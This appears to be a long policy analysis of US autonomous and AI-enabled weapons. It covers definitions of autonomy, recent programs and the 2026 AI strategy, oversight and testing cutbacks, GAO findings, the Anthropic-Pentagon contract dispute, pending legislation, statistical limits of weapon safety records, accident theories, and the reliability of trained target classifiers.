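In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials are wrong to apply the definition of autonomy only to the drone. Bondar and Mande expect software to direct large numbers of drones by combining sensor reports, assigning targets and deciding when to strike, so the choice of target would happen in that software. They would extend the definition to any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

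They go further and write that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a program that merely suggests targets to an officer, and reviewing every such program as a weapon might overwhelm the review process. They may also understate how much the existing rules cover. The Pentagon's dictionary, which Work quotes, defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with "all related equipment", and software that sends drones to attack arguably fits that description.

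If officials assess the drone and the software separately, they could miss that the two together would select and attack targets without a person. The drone's developer could call it semi-autonomous because it attacks only the target it receives, and the software's developer could say that software with no warhead is not a weapon. The 2023 text already gives officials grounds to reject this reasoning, because an operator, who must be a person, must select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets. An explicit rule that officials review such drones and software together would make this requirement harder to overlook, without treating every planning tool as a weapon.

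## AI-enabled weapons and changing oversight, 2023 to 2026

The argument over definitions matters more than it did in 2012 because the department now buys weapons and command software that recognize objects on their own. Engineers specified the target shapes for LOCAAS. They train the newer software on thousands of labeled images instead, and cannot read its rules to see why it might mistake a tractor for a tank.

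### Recognition, jamming and low prices

Jamming is a major reason to put such software on a small drone. A soldier who steers a drone by video loses control of it if the enemy jams the radio signal. Hills and buildings can also block the signal in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone is close to the ground. A drone that can follow the target by itself can finish the attack without the signal.

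Bolt-M, made by Anduril, is a loitering munition that one soldier can carry. In 2024 the Marine Corps picked Anduril as one of three companies to supply such munitions for infantry units. According to Anduril, the operator watches the drone's video, marks an object on the screen and chooses an angle of attack. The software then follows the object and steers the drone into it, even if the link to the operator fails. Bolt-M is semi-autonomous when crews use it this way, because a person selects the object. But once the link is lost, the operator cannot call off the attack if a child walks up to the target or the software starts following the wrong object.

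Other new weapons matter mainly because they are cheap. The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), a one-way attack drone modeled on Iran's Shahed, costs about $35,000. One anti-ship Tomahawk cost about 125 times as much in 1981, even before adjusting for inflation. US forces took LUCAS to the Middle East in December 2025 and first used it in combat against Iran in February 2026. The military has described it as able to operate autonomously, which may mean only that it flies itself to a place someone has chosen. Bryan McGrath's worry about wasting an expensive missile on empty sea would hardly apply to a weapon this cheap, so commanders have one less reason to hold back when they are unsure of a target.

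Cheap drones are more useful in groups, but a person cannot steer hundreds of them at once. In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to prototype software that would coordinate hundreds or thousands of uncrewed vehicles. Such software could divide an area among the drones, combine what they detect and send a second drone if the first one misses.

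Maven, the department's best-known military AI, began in 2017 and is not part of a munition. It detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026 by GAO, Congress's auditor.

| Program | What the software does | What a person does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Finds and labels objects in images and video | Decides what to do with the results | In use |
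| LUCAS | Flies the drone | Chooses where to send it | Used in combat in 2026 |
| Bolt-M | Follows a chosen object and completes the attack, with or without a link | Chooses the object | Marine Corps has bought it for testing and early use |
| Group coordination software | Assigns tasks within a large group of vehicles | Gives the group its mission | Prototypes ordered in 2024 |

None of these descriptions shows a fielded American weapon that uses trained software to choose its own targets. Bolt-M comes closest, but its operator still chooses the target.

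### Replicator and the 2026 AI strategy

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap uncrewed systems by August 2025. She wanted them to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. By the deadline the department had received only hundreds. Reporters attributed the shortfall to unreliable drones, high costs and the difficulty of finding software that could control many types together. Late in 2025 the department handed the effort to a new organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

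Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth then tried to speed up the whole department. His AI strategy of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026) calls for an "AI-first" force and names seven projects to set the pace. Two directly concern weapons. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project had six months to give users a first demonstration.

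Several of the strategy's orders affect safety:

- The department must be able to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers" to rapid fielding, and the memo lists testing and certification among the places to look for them.
- Developers should put AI in operators' hands, collect feedback within days and update the software faster than an enemy can adapt.

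The 30-day rule mainly concerns general-purpose models, not the recognition software inside a munition. But if Agent Network uses a general-purpose model to help plan attacks, testers may have only weeks to examine one version before the next arrives. The directive on autonomous weapons requires them to check that software changes have not weakened important safety features, but sets no minimum time for the check.

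The board's waiver power could extend to both the directive and the system safety standard, because they are department policy, not statutes, and the strategy makes no exception for weapon safety. The board could sensibly remove a duplicate security approval that delays a software repair, but it could also waive a safety analysis because a program is behind schedule.

### The argument for moving faster

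Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what its users intend. In a speech quoted by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats barriers to testing, data sharing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences."

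The Senate Appropriations Committee shares his concern about delay. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the "lagging pace" at which the military buys innovative technology and says the military has been slow to apply the lessons of recent wars to training. The committee recommends more money for drones and defenses against them.

The history of automated weapons gives this argument some support. Thirty-seven sailors died on the *Stark* while its automatic gun was in standby, and the corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day late. If a review delays a weapon for five years, it cannot protect anyone during that time, and soldiers may have to use something less accurate.

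But the Patriot repair was late because of transport and a vague warning, not because testers were too careful. Replicator also seems to have missed its target mostly because of problems with the drones, their cost and their software. The strategy does not estimate how many losses slow adoption causes or compare them with the losses that weaker testing might cause, so its claim about which risk is greater is a judgment.

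The Defense Department used to describe safety work as a way to adopt AI faster. GAO notes that the department's 2022 plan for "Responsible AI", its term for making AI safe and trustworthy, aimed to speed adoption by overcoming hesitancy. That is plausible for weapons, because commanders who lose trust in a weapon may keep it switched off for much of the time saved by fielding it quickly. The Air Force's restrictions on Patriot after the 2003 accidents, for example, were still largely in place 14 years later.

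### A smaller testing office and a new command

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, in 1983 so that someone other than the service buying a weapon would judge how it performs in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said some of its work was redundant and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

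The services carry out most operational tests themselves, so a smaller DOT&E need not mean fewer tests. But it leaves fewer people who are independent of the program they are judging and can object that a test was too easy. Such independence was useful in 1988, when Congress's auditors pointed out how predictable the Aegis tests were.

Meanwhile, the department has been concentrating authority over drones. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, in a memo that became public in July. The job title, "direct reporting portfolio manager", implies that the manager reports to the department's leadership rather than through one of the services.

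Meanwhile, in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a larger change, a combatant command for robotic warfare under a four-star officer (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). On 30 September Hegseth announced his own plan for one, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would have some of the powers of a military service.

The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the schedule that its planners issued on 30 November:

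| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the services, including on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability, meaning that the command can start doing its job |

A new combatant command of this kind needs authorization from Congress. The planners write that if Congress passes no legislation, the secretary can delegate powers he already has.

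One organization could fix problems that no single service is responsible for. It could set common training for drone operators, collect accident reports from every service and require that one service's drones recognize another's vehicles. The Air Force's early missile program had no organization with such central responsibility, which contributed to the silo explosions. But the new command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and deliver combat power, and the wording that Vincent quotes does not include safety. The planners have not publicly explained how the command will work with the safety boards or the senior officials who review autonomous weapons. If its commander is judged on how many drones reach units, somebody outside the command will need the authority to stop an unsafe drone.

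### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO's review is a rare account of how AI projects handled safety before most of these changes. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The ten included its five military services, Special Operations Command and several intelligence and defense agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, but not all of them were weapons.

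The auditors compared the projects with six Responsible AI tenets that the deputy secretary set out in 2021, which include oversight, verification and monitoring. The tenets are less binding than the directive on autonomous weapons. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction, though the Pentagon has signaled that its staff should follow them (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

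Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in real operations. System safety requires teams to find hazards, so these reports are not necessarily a bad sign. The four projects whose officials reported no identified risks may be more concerning, unless they were too new for a serious analysis.

Other answers are harder to excuse. Four officials said the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) puts this more strongly, reporting that none of the requirements matched. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, while the other seven said someone would. Trained software can become less accurate when the enemy changes its camouflage or the landscape changes with the season. Without monitoring,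 the first sign of lost accuracy may be a mistaken attack.

These numbers cannot show how common such problems are, because GAO did not choose its ten projects to represent the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February 2026. Even if it had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share between about 12 and 74 percent. Some projects were also at an early stage, when requirements are often incomplete. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it cannot show the effects of the January 2026 strategy.

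GAO's findings about the department's central offices do not depend on this small sample. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarizes several of them:

- **Coordination:** The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department described problems during the gap that it could have helped with. It has met again since, but still has no charter that says how often it must meet.
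- **Staff:** The office responsible for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized jobs by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest while the department restructured it.
- **Unfinished work:** Of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan, 29 were incomplete in April 2026.
- **Access:** The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said that companies did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their models.

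The Air Force's complaint is especially relevant to weapons, because a reviewer who does not know which images a company used for training cannot tell whether they included the vehicles civilians drive in a particular country.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staffing problem. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October, according to NPR.

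### The dispute with Anthropic

Some limits on military AI come from the companies that sell it. Anthropic let the department use its AI model Claude but kept contract terms that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The January strategy requires contracts to allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute that followed, drawing on a federal appeals court's opinion. Hegseth demanded on 24 February that Anthropic accept such a term, and the company refused two days later. In March he declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The department argues that a supplier's usage policy must not limit lawful military operations, and that relying on Claude had become a danger to national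 security. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Anthropic, which holds that language models are not ready for fully autonomous weapons, has requested a rehearing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motives, and that he skipped the notice the law requires. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted in November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

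The court was deciding what the secretary may do under a procurement law, so its ruling will not settle whether a language model can choose targets reliably. A supplier's refusal is a limited safeguard, since the department can buy a model from another company. The refusal does impose one restriction that the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive, but a private company decides what that restriction is. The department's objection to that would be more persuasive if its own reviews of autonomous weapons were open to some outside scrutiny.

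### The Senate panel's rules and the defense bill

Congress could set limits that depend on neither a supplier nor the secretary. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that included rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules, which drew mainly on a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The rules also included parts of Senator Mark Kelly's proposal to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

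The draft is not hostile to these weapons. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and would allow lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also require:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop the system;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
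- testing in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, overseen by DOT&E;
- a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

It would write the directive's senior review into law and prohibit using AI or autonomy to decide on a nuclear launch. It would not include another senator's proposed ban on using AI in choosing nuclear targets.

Some of these rules would address failures that have already killed people. Better records might have exposed Patriot's timing error sooner, and a repository of near misses would have given Hawley more than anecdotes when he warned the Army about automatic mode. But the department would have to protect crews who report near misses, because operators who expect a reprimand have good reason to keep quiet.

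The rule on supervision could be the most difficult to apply. Read strictly, it would require a way to stop Bolt-M after jamming has cut its link, when nobody can reach it. Its makers might satisfy the rule with software that breaks off the attack if the target becomes unclear, but this would leave the decision with the same software whose mistakes the rule is meant to catch. The draft would also give DOT&E more work after the department had halved that office's staff and requested much less money for it.

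The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy group, urged Congress in October to keep strong rules in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). The House Armed Services Committee has put more emphasis on speed, promising in its summary of the bill to accelerate autonomous systems (*FY27 NDAA*).

The House and Senate each released a version of the bill on 8 December, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The House version, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed vessels, an alternative route for testing some weapons, and DOT&E's deputy directors and annual reports. The Senate committee's rules will bind the department only if the final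 bill keeps them and becomes law. Unlike the existing directive, they would then be protected from waiver by the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive only requirements that are not in a statute.

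## How strong the eighty-year safety record is

The safety record of older weapons partly determines how strict the rules for new ones need to be. Work claims eight decades of safe and reliable use in combat. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, wrote something similar in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report. But the commission's "more than eight decades" refers to how long the military has used autonomous functions, not how safely. Work was also the commission's vice chairman, so the chapter is not independent support for his claim.

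### The case for the record

The known accidents are few given how long these weapons have been in service. The Phalanx gun has been on Navy ships since 1980, and its best-known accidents killed one person. American Patriot crews are known to have killed three friendly aircrew since 1984.

Guided weapons are also far more accurate than the bombs they replaced. In the bombing of Germany, half of the American bombs fell within a circle of about 1.2 square miles around the aim point. If half of a guided weapon's shots land within 30 feet of the aim point, that circle is about 12,000 times smaller. This accuracy makes people who live near a target much safer, but it doesn't protect people whom the attacker mistakes for the target.

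Such mistakes are common when people choose the targets. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the military research center CNA, found that misidentification caused about as many civilian casualties in Afghanistan as strikes on real targets that also hit bystanders (CNA 2018). In May 2011, American soldiers in Kunar Province saw a group digging on a ridge near a position they had been attacked from. One person seemed to have a weapon slung over his back. The soldiers fired, killing a girl and wounding four others, aged 6 to 17, who had been cutting grass with sickles. In Uruzgan Province in 2010, analysts watching a drone's video told its crew they saw children in a convoy. The warning never reached the ground troops who were deciding whether to attack, and the strike caused 23 civilian casualties.

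People also attack their own side. According to CNA, friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties (17 percent) in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A-10 attack aircraft killed at least 10 Marines near Nasiriyah. Patriot killed three aircrew, but two were British, so it can account for at most one of the 19. Pilots and ground troops fired far more often than Patriot did, however, so these totals do not show whether people or Patriot were more likely to make a mistake on any one occasion.

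### Where the Afghanistan figure comes from

Work's comparison with human error relies heavily on one statistic, that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. In his endnote, he cites the CNA report and a May 2020 email from Lewis. He writes that Lewis analyzed more than 1,000 incidents and that in 50 percent of them, the person deciding whether to attack had mistaken civilians for a lawful target.

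The endnote therefore counts incidents, while Work's main text counts casualties. CNA also counts casualties, but gives no footnote for the figure. The two measures could differ widely. Suppose that in five of ten incidents, soldiers mistake a civilian for a fighter and kill one person each time. In each of the other five, a bomb hits real fighters and also kills four bystanders. Misidentification then causes half of the incidents but only five of the 25 civilian deaths, or 20 percent. Both versions of the Afghan figure could be true, but a reader cannot check either without Lewis's data.

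Even an exact figure for the share of harm that came from misidentification would not show that machines do better than people. It would not measure how often people misidentified what they saw, and it includes no comparable set of decisions by machines. A weapon that looks for ships at sea also has an easier task than a soldier trying to tell a farmer from an insurgent. Lewis recommends comparing the rate of mistaken attacks by autonomous weapons with the rate by other weapons.

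Analysts would also struggle to decide which mistakes count as human. CNA lists Patriot's 2003 attack on a Navy F/A-18 among its examples of fallible human judgment, because the officer ordered the launchers to ready without examining the track. A radar plane had correctly reported the jet as friendly, but Patriot did not match that report to its own track. Analysts could therefore blame the pilot's death on the officer, the software or the link between the radar plane and Patriot. If they blame the operator whenever one was present, automated weapons will look safer than they are.

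### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a weapon has a fixed chance *p* of attacking the wrong target each time it fires. The chance that it fires *n* times without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record.

| Engagements without a mistake | Highest error rate consistent with the record |
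|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A weapon that has fired 50 times in combat without a mistake could still attack the wrong target once in every 17 engagements. Its years in service do not affect this calculation.

Several of the more autonomous weapons, including the anti-ship Tomahawk, LOCAAS, CAPTOR and SAGE, never faced an enemy in combat, and Navy crews have rarely let Aegis fire by itself. These weapons can add decades to the safety record but little evidence about how well they choose targets.

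Time on standby provides some evidence about other hazards, such as a missile launching because of an electrical fault. It provides little evidence about target selection, because a gun in standby cannot select a helicopter and fire at it. Hours in automatic mode provide more evidence if friendly aircraft are nearby, since each aircraft that passes safely is a small test, but they provide very little over empty sea.

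Combining different weapons into one record can also hide how dangerous one of them is. Suppose pilots fired 10,000 heat-seeking missiles at aircraft they had identified correctly, with no mistakes, and two of 11 Patriot engagements were mistakes. The combined error rate would be 0.02 percent, while Patriot's own rate would be 18 percent. Work's claim has a similar weakness, because most of the combat experience behind it comes from weapons whose targets people had already chosen.

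The public record of accidents is also incomplete. Some submarines sank in the Second World War with no survivors to explain why. Hawley heard about Patriot's close calls in 1991 only through anecdotes. The services do not routinely publish how many times each weapon has fired in automatic mode, so outsiders often know neither the number of engagements nor the number of mistakes. The Defense Science Board wrote of the 2003 Patriot incidents that, even after a formal investigation, there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of failure.

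The labels that officials choose can make accidents harder to count. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used a new phrase, "incorrect targeting", for the loss of an F-16 in December, while Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) kept the older term, "friendly fire". A researcher who searches official reports for the older term may miss later cases. Early attributions can also be wrong. Accounts differ on whether an automated missile system or a pilot was responsible for the loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait, so an analyst's count of automated weapons accidents could depend on which account they use.

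### Patriot's two mistakes in 11 engagements

For Patriot in 2003, the numbers of mistakes and engagements are both public. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) is one source for the count of two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18 percent.

The count is fairly well supported. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) gives the same numbers in nearly the same words, so it probably relies on the same source. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, which draws on Pentagon reports, provides better support. It also lists nine missiles and two aircraft destroyed, plus six missiles that Patriot crews did not fire at because of where they were going to land.

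*Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) says that the Army documented 23 Iraqi missile launches, but Patriot did not engage all of them. The Defense Science Board's list of briefings includes one on "Patriot Volleys 2-15", which suggests at least 15 volleys. If each were a separate engagement, the two mistakes would be 13 percent of engagements instead of 18 percent.

Eleven engagements are a very small sample. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate, given two attacks on friendly forces in 11 engagements, is 2.3 to 51.8 percent. The data therefore cannot distinguish a system that attacks its own side about once in 40 engagements from one that does so half the time.

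The real uncertainty is greater, because the calculation assumes that every engagement is an independent trial with the same chance of error. The two mistakes had different causes, and the batteries changed their procedures after the first one. The result also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Patriot had made the same two mistakes with the same software but engaged 90 Iraqi missiles instead of nine, only 2 percent of its engagements would have been against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired no missiles, the figure would have been 100 percent.

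The rate of one shootdown per 20,500 friendly flights is a better measure of the danger to pilots. Its 95 percent interval runs from roughly one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. This rate also applies only to that campaign, with its faulty IFF and closely spaced radars. The rate in the next war could be much lower if the IFF is repaired, or much higher if the software has a new fault.

Patriot's 18 percent is a share of engagements, not casualties. It therefore doesn't show that Patriot was about as dangerous as the people who caused 17 percent of American casualties in the same war.

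### Three explanations of accidents

Because there are so few accidents to count, predicting the next one requires knowing why the earlier ones happened. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarizes the theory's claim that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in a sufficiently complex system with enough feedback loops. The theory also emphasizes tight coupling, in which trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it.

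Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues replied by studying organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear plants. They found that these high-reliability organizations study near misses, seek several explanations for anything odd, and keep some people aware of the whole operation. They also practice handling surprises and let anyone raise an alarm and halt work.

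Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories start too late, because they focus on what happens after a weapon enters service. His software development theory covers the earlier years, when contractors and procurement officials decide what the software will do.

| Theory | Why accidents happen | What investigators should find |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Complex, tightly coupled parts interact in ways nobody foresaw | A new and surprising combination of events |
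| High-reliability organizations | The organization did not train its people well or learn from errors | Inexperienced crews, ignored warnings, people afraid to speak up |
| Software development | Users had too little influence while designers could still change the system | A known or discoverable fault that had become expensive to correct |

The most useful evidence for choosing between the first and third theories is whether people knew about the fault beforehand. Testers already knew that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, the error that destroyed the British Tornado. Philip Coyle, a former director of the Pentagon's operational testing office, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests in the early 1990s had revealed communications problems when air defense systems tried to identify friendly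 aircraft. The Tornado's loss was therefore not much of a surprise, which favors Ding's theory. The false missile track that led to the F/A-18's loss came from radars interfering with one another, which fits normal accident theory better, as Ding acknowledges.

A known fault can also be evidence of a poorly run organization, since somebody could have warned the crews. Hawley's 2007 account describes an Army culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Ding doubts that better operators could have overruled the computer in the final minute, but better crews might have demanded a repair years earlier.

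Ding also draws evidence from the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker, although it involved navigation software instead of a weapon. Ten sailors died after the crew became confused about which station controlled the steering and propellers. Partly because the captain did not understand some of the navigation system's automatic functions, he had become used to running it in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations usually see experienced operators' ability to work around the rules as an advantage, but here the workaround made an accident more likely. In a later Navy survey, crews overwhelmingly preferred physical controls to touch screens.

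Ding also describes a success from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when the Air Force planned 2,627 flights with software that its own developers had built in short cycles with frequent feedback from users. When demand overloaded the program, the team fixed it within 12 hours. This shows that close contact with users can speed up repairs. But it was a single 17-day mission, and the software scheduled flights rather than choosing targets.

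Ding's selection of cases is a larger weakness. He examines three accidents involving systems developed by the older method, which gave users little chance to shape them, and one success developed by a different method. The military used the older method for much of its software, including software on ships that never shot down an airliner. To show that this method raises the accident rate, he would need to compare many systems of both kinds, including those that had no accidents.

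The *Gettysburg*'s attack on two American jets in 2024 supports the organizational theory more strongly. Dietterich, citing Scharre, reports that the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after the *Vincennes* disaster. On the *Gettysburg*, however, sailors did not know that their IFF was failing, and people who recognized the mistake could not stop the attack quickly. The practices may have weakened over the years. But calling an organization reliable until it has an accident and unreliable afterward would be circular. A fair test would assess its habits beforehand and see whether they predicted its accident rate.

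Normal accident theory is even harder to test, because its prediction that accidents are inevitable is consistent with a long period without accidents as well as with a disaster. It is more useful for helping engineers look for interactions between components that separate tests miss.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an AI policy group, takes a position close to Ding's, attributing the main risks of AI-enabled weapons to design rather than operators. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon enters service. The *Gettysburg* incident suggests that this goes too far, since better reporting of the IFF failures would have given the crew reason to doubt the ship's display without any change to the weapon.

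How far a good record applies beyond the system that earned it also depends on which theories are right. If reliability depends mainly on the organization, Aegis's record is partly due to crews the Navy trained for months, and it is weak evidence that a drone would be safe in the hands of soldiers with a few days of instruction. If Ding is right, the record applies to particular software versions, and a large update makes some of it obsolete. If normal accident theory is right, connecting two weapons with good records can create a danger that neither had alone.

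### Whether air defense made weak human control seem normal

Accident counts may also miss a gradual change in what people consider acceptable. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, scholars of international politics, argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that decades of automated air defense have made a reduced human role seem normal. As computers took over more of the work, operators became supervisors who had to judge a machine's conclusions with little time and limited understanding. Militaries could then cite these systems as evidence that such supervision was acceptable. Besides the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases, Bode and Watts examine two airliners that non-US forces shot down, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

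Patriot's history supports them. The Army first told crews not to use automatic mode, then made it the default, and Hawley writes that developers and users "edged into" the situation of 2003. Official policy also drew on earlier practice. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper for United Nations talks, says the Pentagon group behind Directive 3000.09 considered how the military had already used autonomy, including lessons learned. The directive then exempted supervised air defenses from its senior review.

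But the change went in both directions. The Navy usually kept a person between identification and firing on Aegis ships, and the Air Force sharply restricted Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns. Commanders who had fully accepted weak supervision would have had little reason to do either. People can also learn from past practice without approving all of it. Bode and Watts are more persuasive about the Army before 2003 than about the US military as a whole.

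A more basic objection is that they look for human control at the wrong moment. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguishes control over a weapon from human involvement while it operates. People control a gun if they decide where it may fire, what speeds count as threatening and when to switch it on, even if nobody approves each shot. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) similarly argues that any analysis of human control should center on the military's whole targeting process.

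Evidence from Afghanistan suggests that decisions made before a fight can prevent mistakes during it. From 2009, commanders there put more effort into learning what normal civilian activity looked like in an area. They also positioned snipers in advance so that troops would have less need to call for artillery or bombs. These steps left soldiers with fewer difficult decisions to make in the middle of a fight. CNA reports that civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the mission or increase in friendly casualties.

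Human control exercised in advance can also be poor. People chose the overly broad criteria that made Patriot classify the Tornado as a missile, and nobody narrowed them before the war. In Afghanistan, a soldier still made the final decision to fire after careful planning, so the success there is not evidence that planning can safely replace that decision.

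## Whether target limits and testing work for learned software

Planning before a fight can replace human decisions during it only if weapons stay within their preset limits without supervision. Engineers developed target libraries, search limits and test programs for weapons that followed rules the engineers could read. Learned software does not meet some of the conditions that made these safeguards work.

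### Target libraries and trained classifiers

A target library works if engineers know which features identify a target and the weapon ignores anything without them. For a missile that homes on an air defense radar, the library might list the radar's frequency, the length of its pulses and the interval between them. The missile measures these in each signal it receives and compares them with the list. An engineer who sees that a merchant ship's radar would also match can narrow the range of values the library accepts.

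A trained image classifier stores what it has learned as millions of numbers, not as a list that an engineer can read. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers until the classifier's labels match those that people gave to thousands of pictures. The classifier then scores a new picture for each type of object in its training and usually picks the type with the highest score. If those types are tanks, missile launchers and trucks, it will give a combine harvester one of the three labels unless engineers have added a way to reject it. By default, then, a classifier lacks the library's main safety feature, which was to ignore everything unfamiliar.

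Engineers also don't choose which features a classifier uses. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested whether classifiers use the background in radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained a classifier on what remained. It still identified the right type 63 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for random guessing. Another classifier, trained on complete images from two simple scenes, was right 96.8 percent of the time in those scenes but only 22.8 percent of the time in three new, more cluttered ones. Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8 percent, so the background had been causing some of the errors.

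These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because a weapon looking for tanks would not need to tell one model of car from another. In a more worrying test, Shaya trained a classifier on images of 30 vehicle types from the viewing angle used in the test, and of the other ten types only from an angle 45 degrees away. The classifier misidentified 89.5 percent of the test images of those ten types as one of the 30. A system using a signature library would normally have ignored a vehicle that was missing from the library.

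Software that can decline to answer is one replacement for the library's built-in caution. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a classifier for road vehicles that does this when its confidence score is low. On images from a new source, it declined to label 25 percent of minivans, up from 2.4 percent, and wrong labels increased very little. But this works only if confidence falls when the software is likely to be wrong. Shaya suggests a check that does not depend on the confidence score. The system can compare its viewing angle with the angles in its training images and refer the decision to an analyst if the gap is large. A munition that has lost its radio link would have to break off the attack instead.

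The military has already had trouble using learned software in unfamiliar surroundings. According to ARI, Maven's image software was trained mainly on images of Afghanistan and was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine in 2022 until the US collected satellite images of Ukraine for further training. Performance can also vary within one country. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose classifier on military vehicles in three videos from Ukraine, and it was right 81, 45 and 88 percent of the time. The classifier had no special training for the task and the test used only 289 images, but a buyer who saw only the third video would still have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the second.

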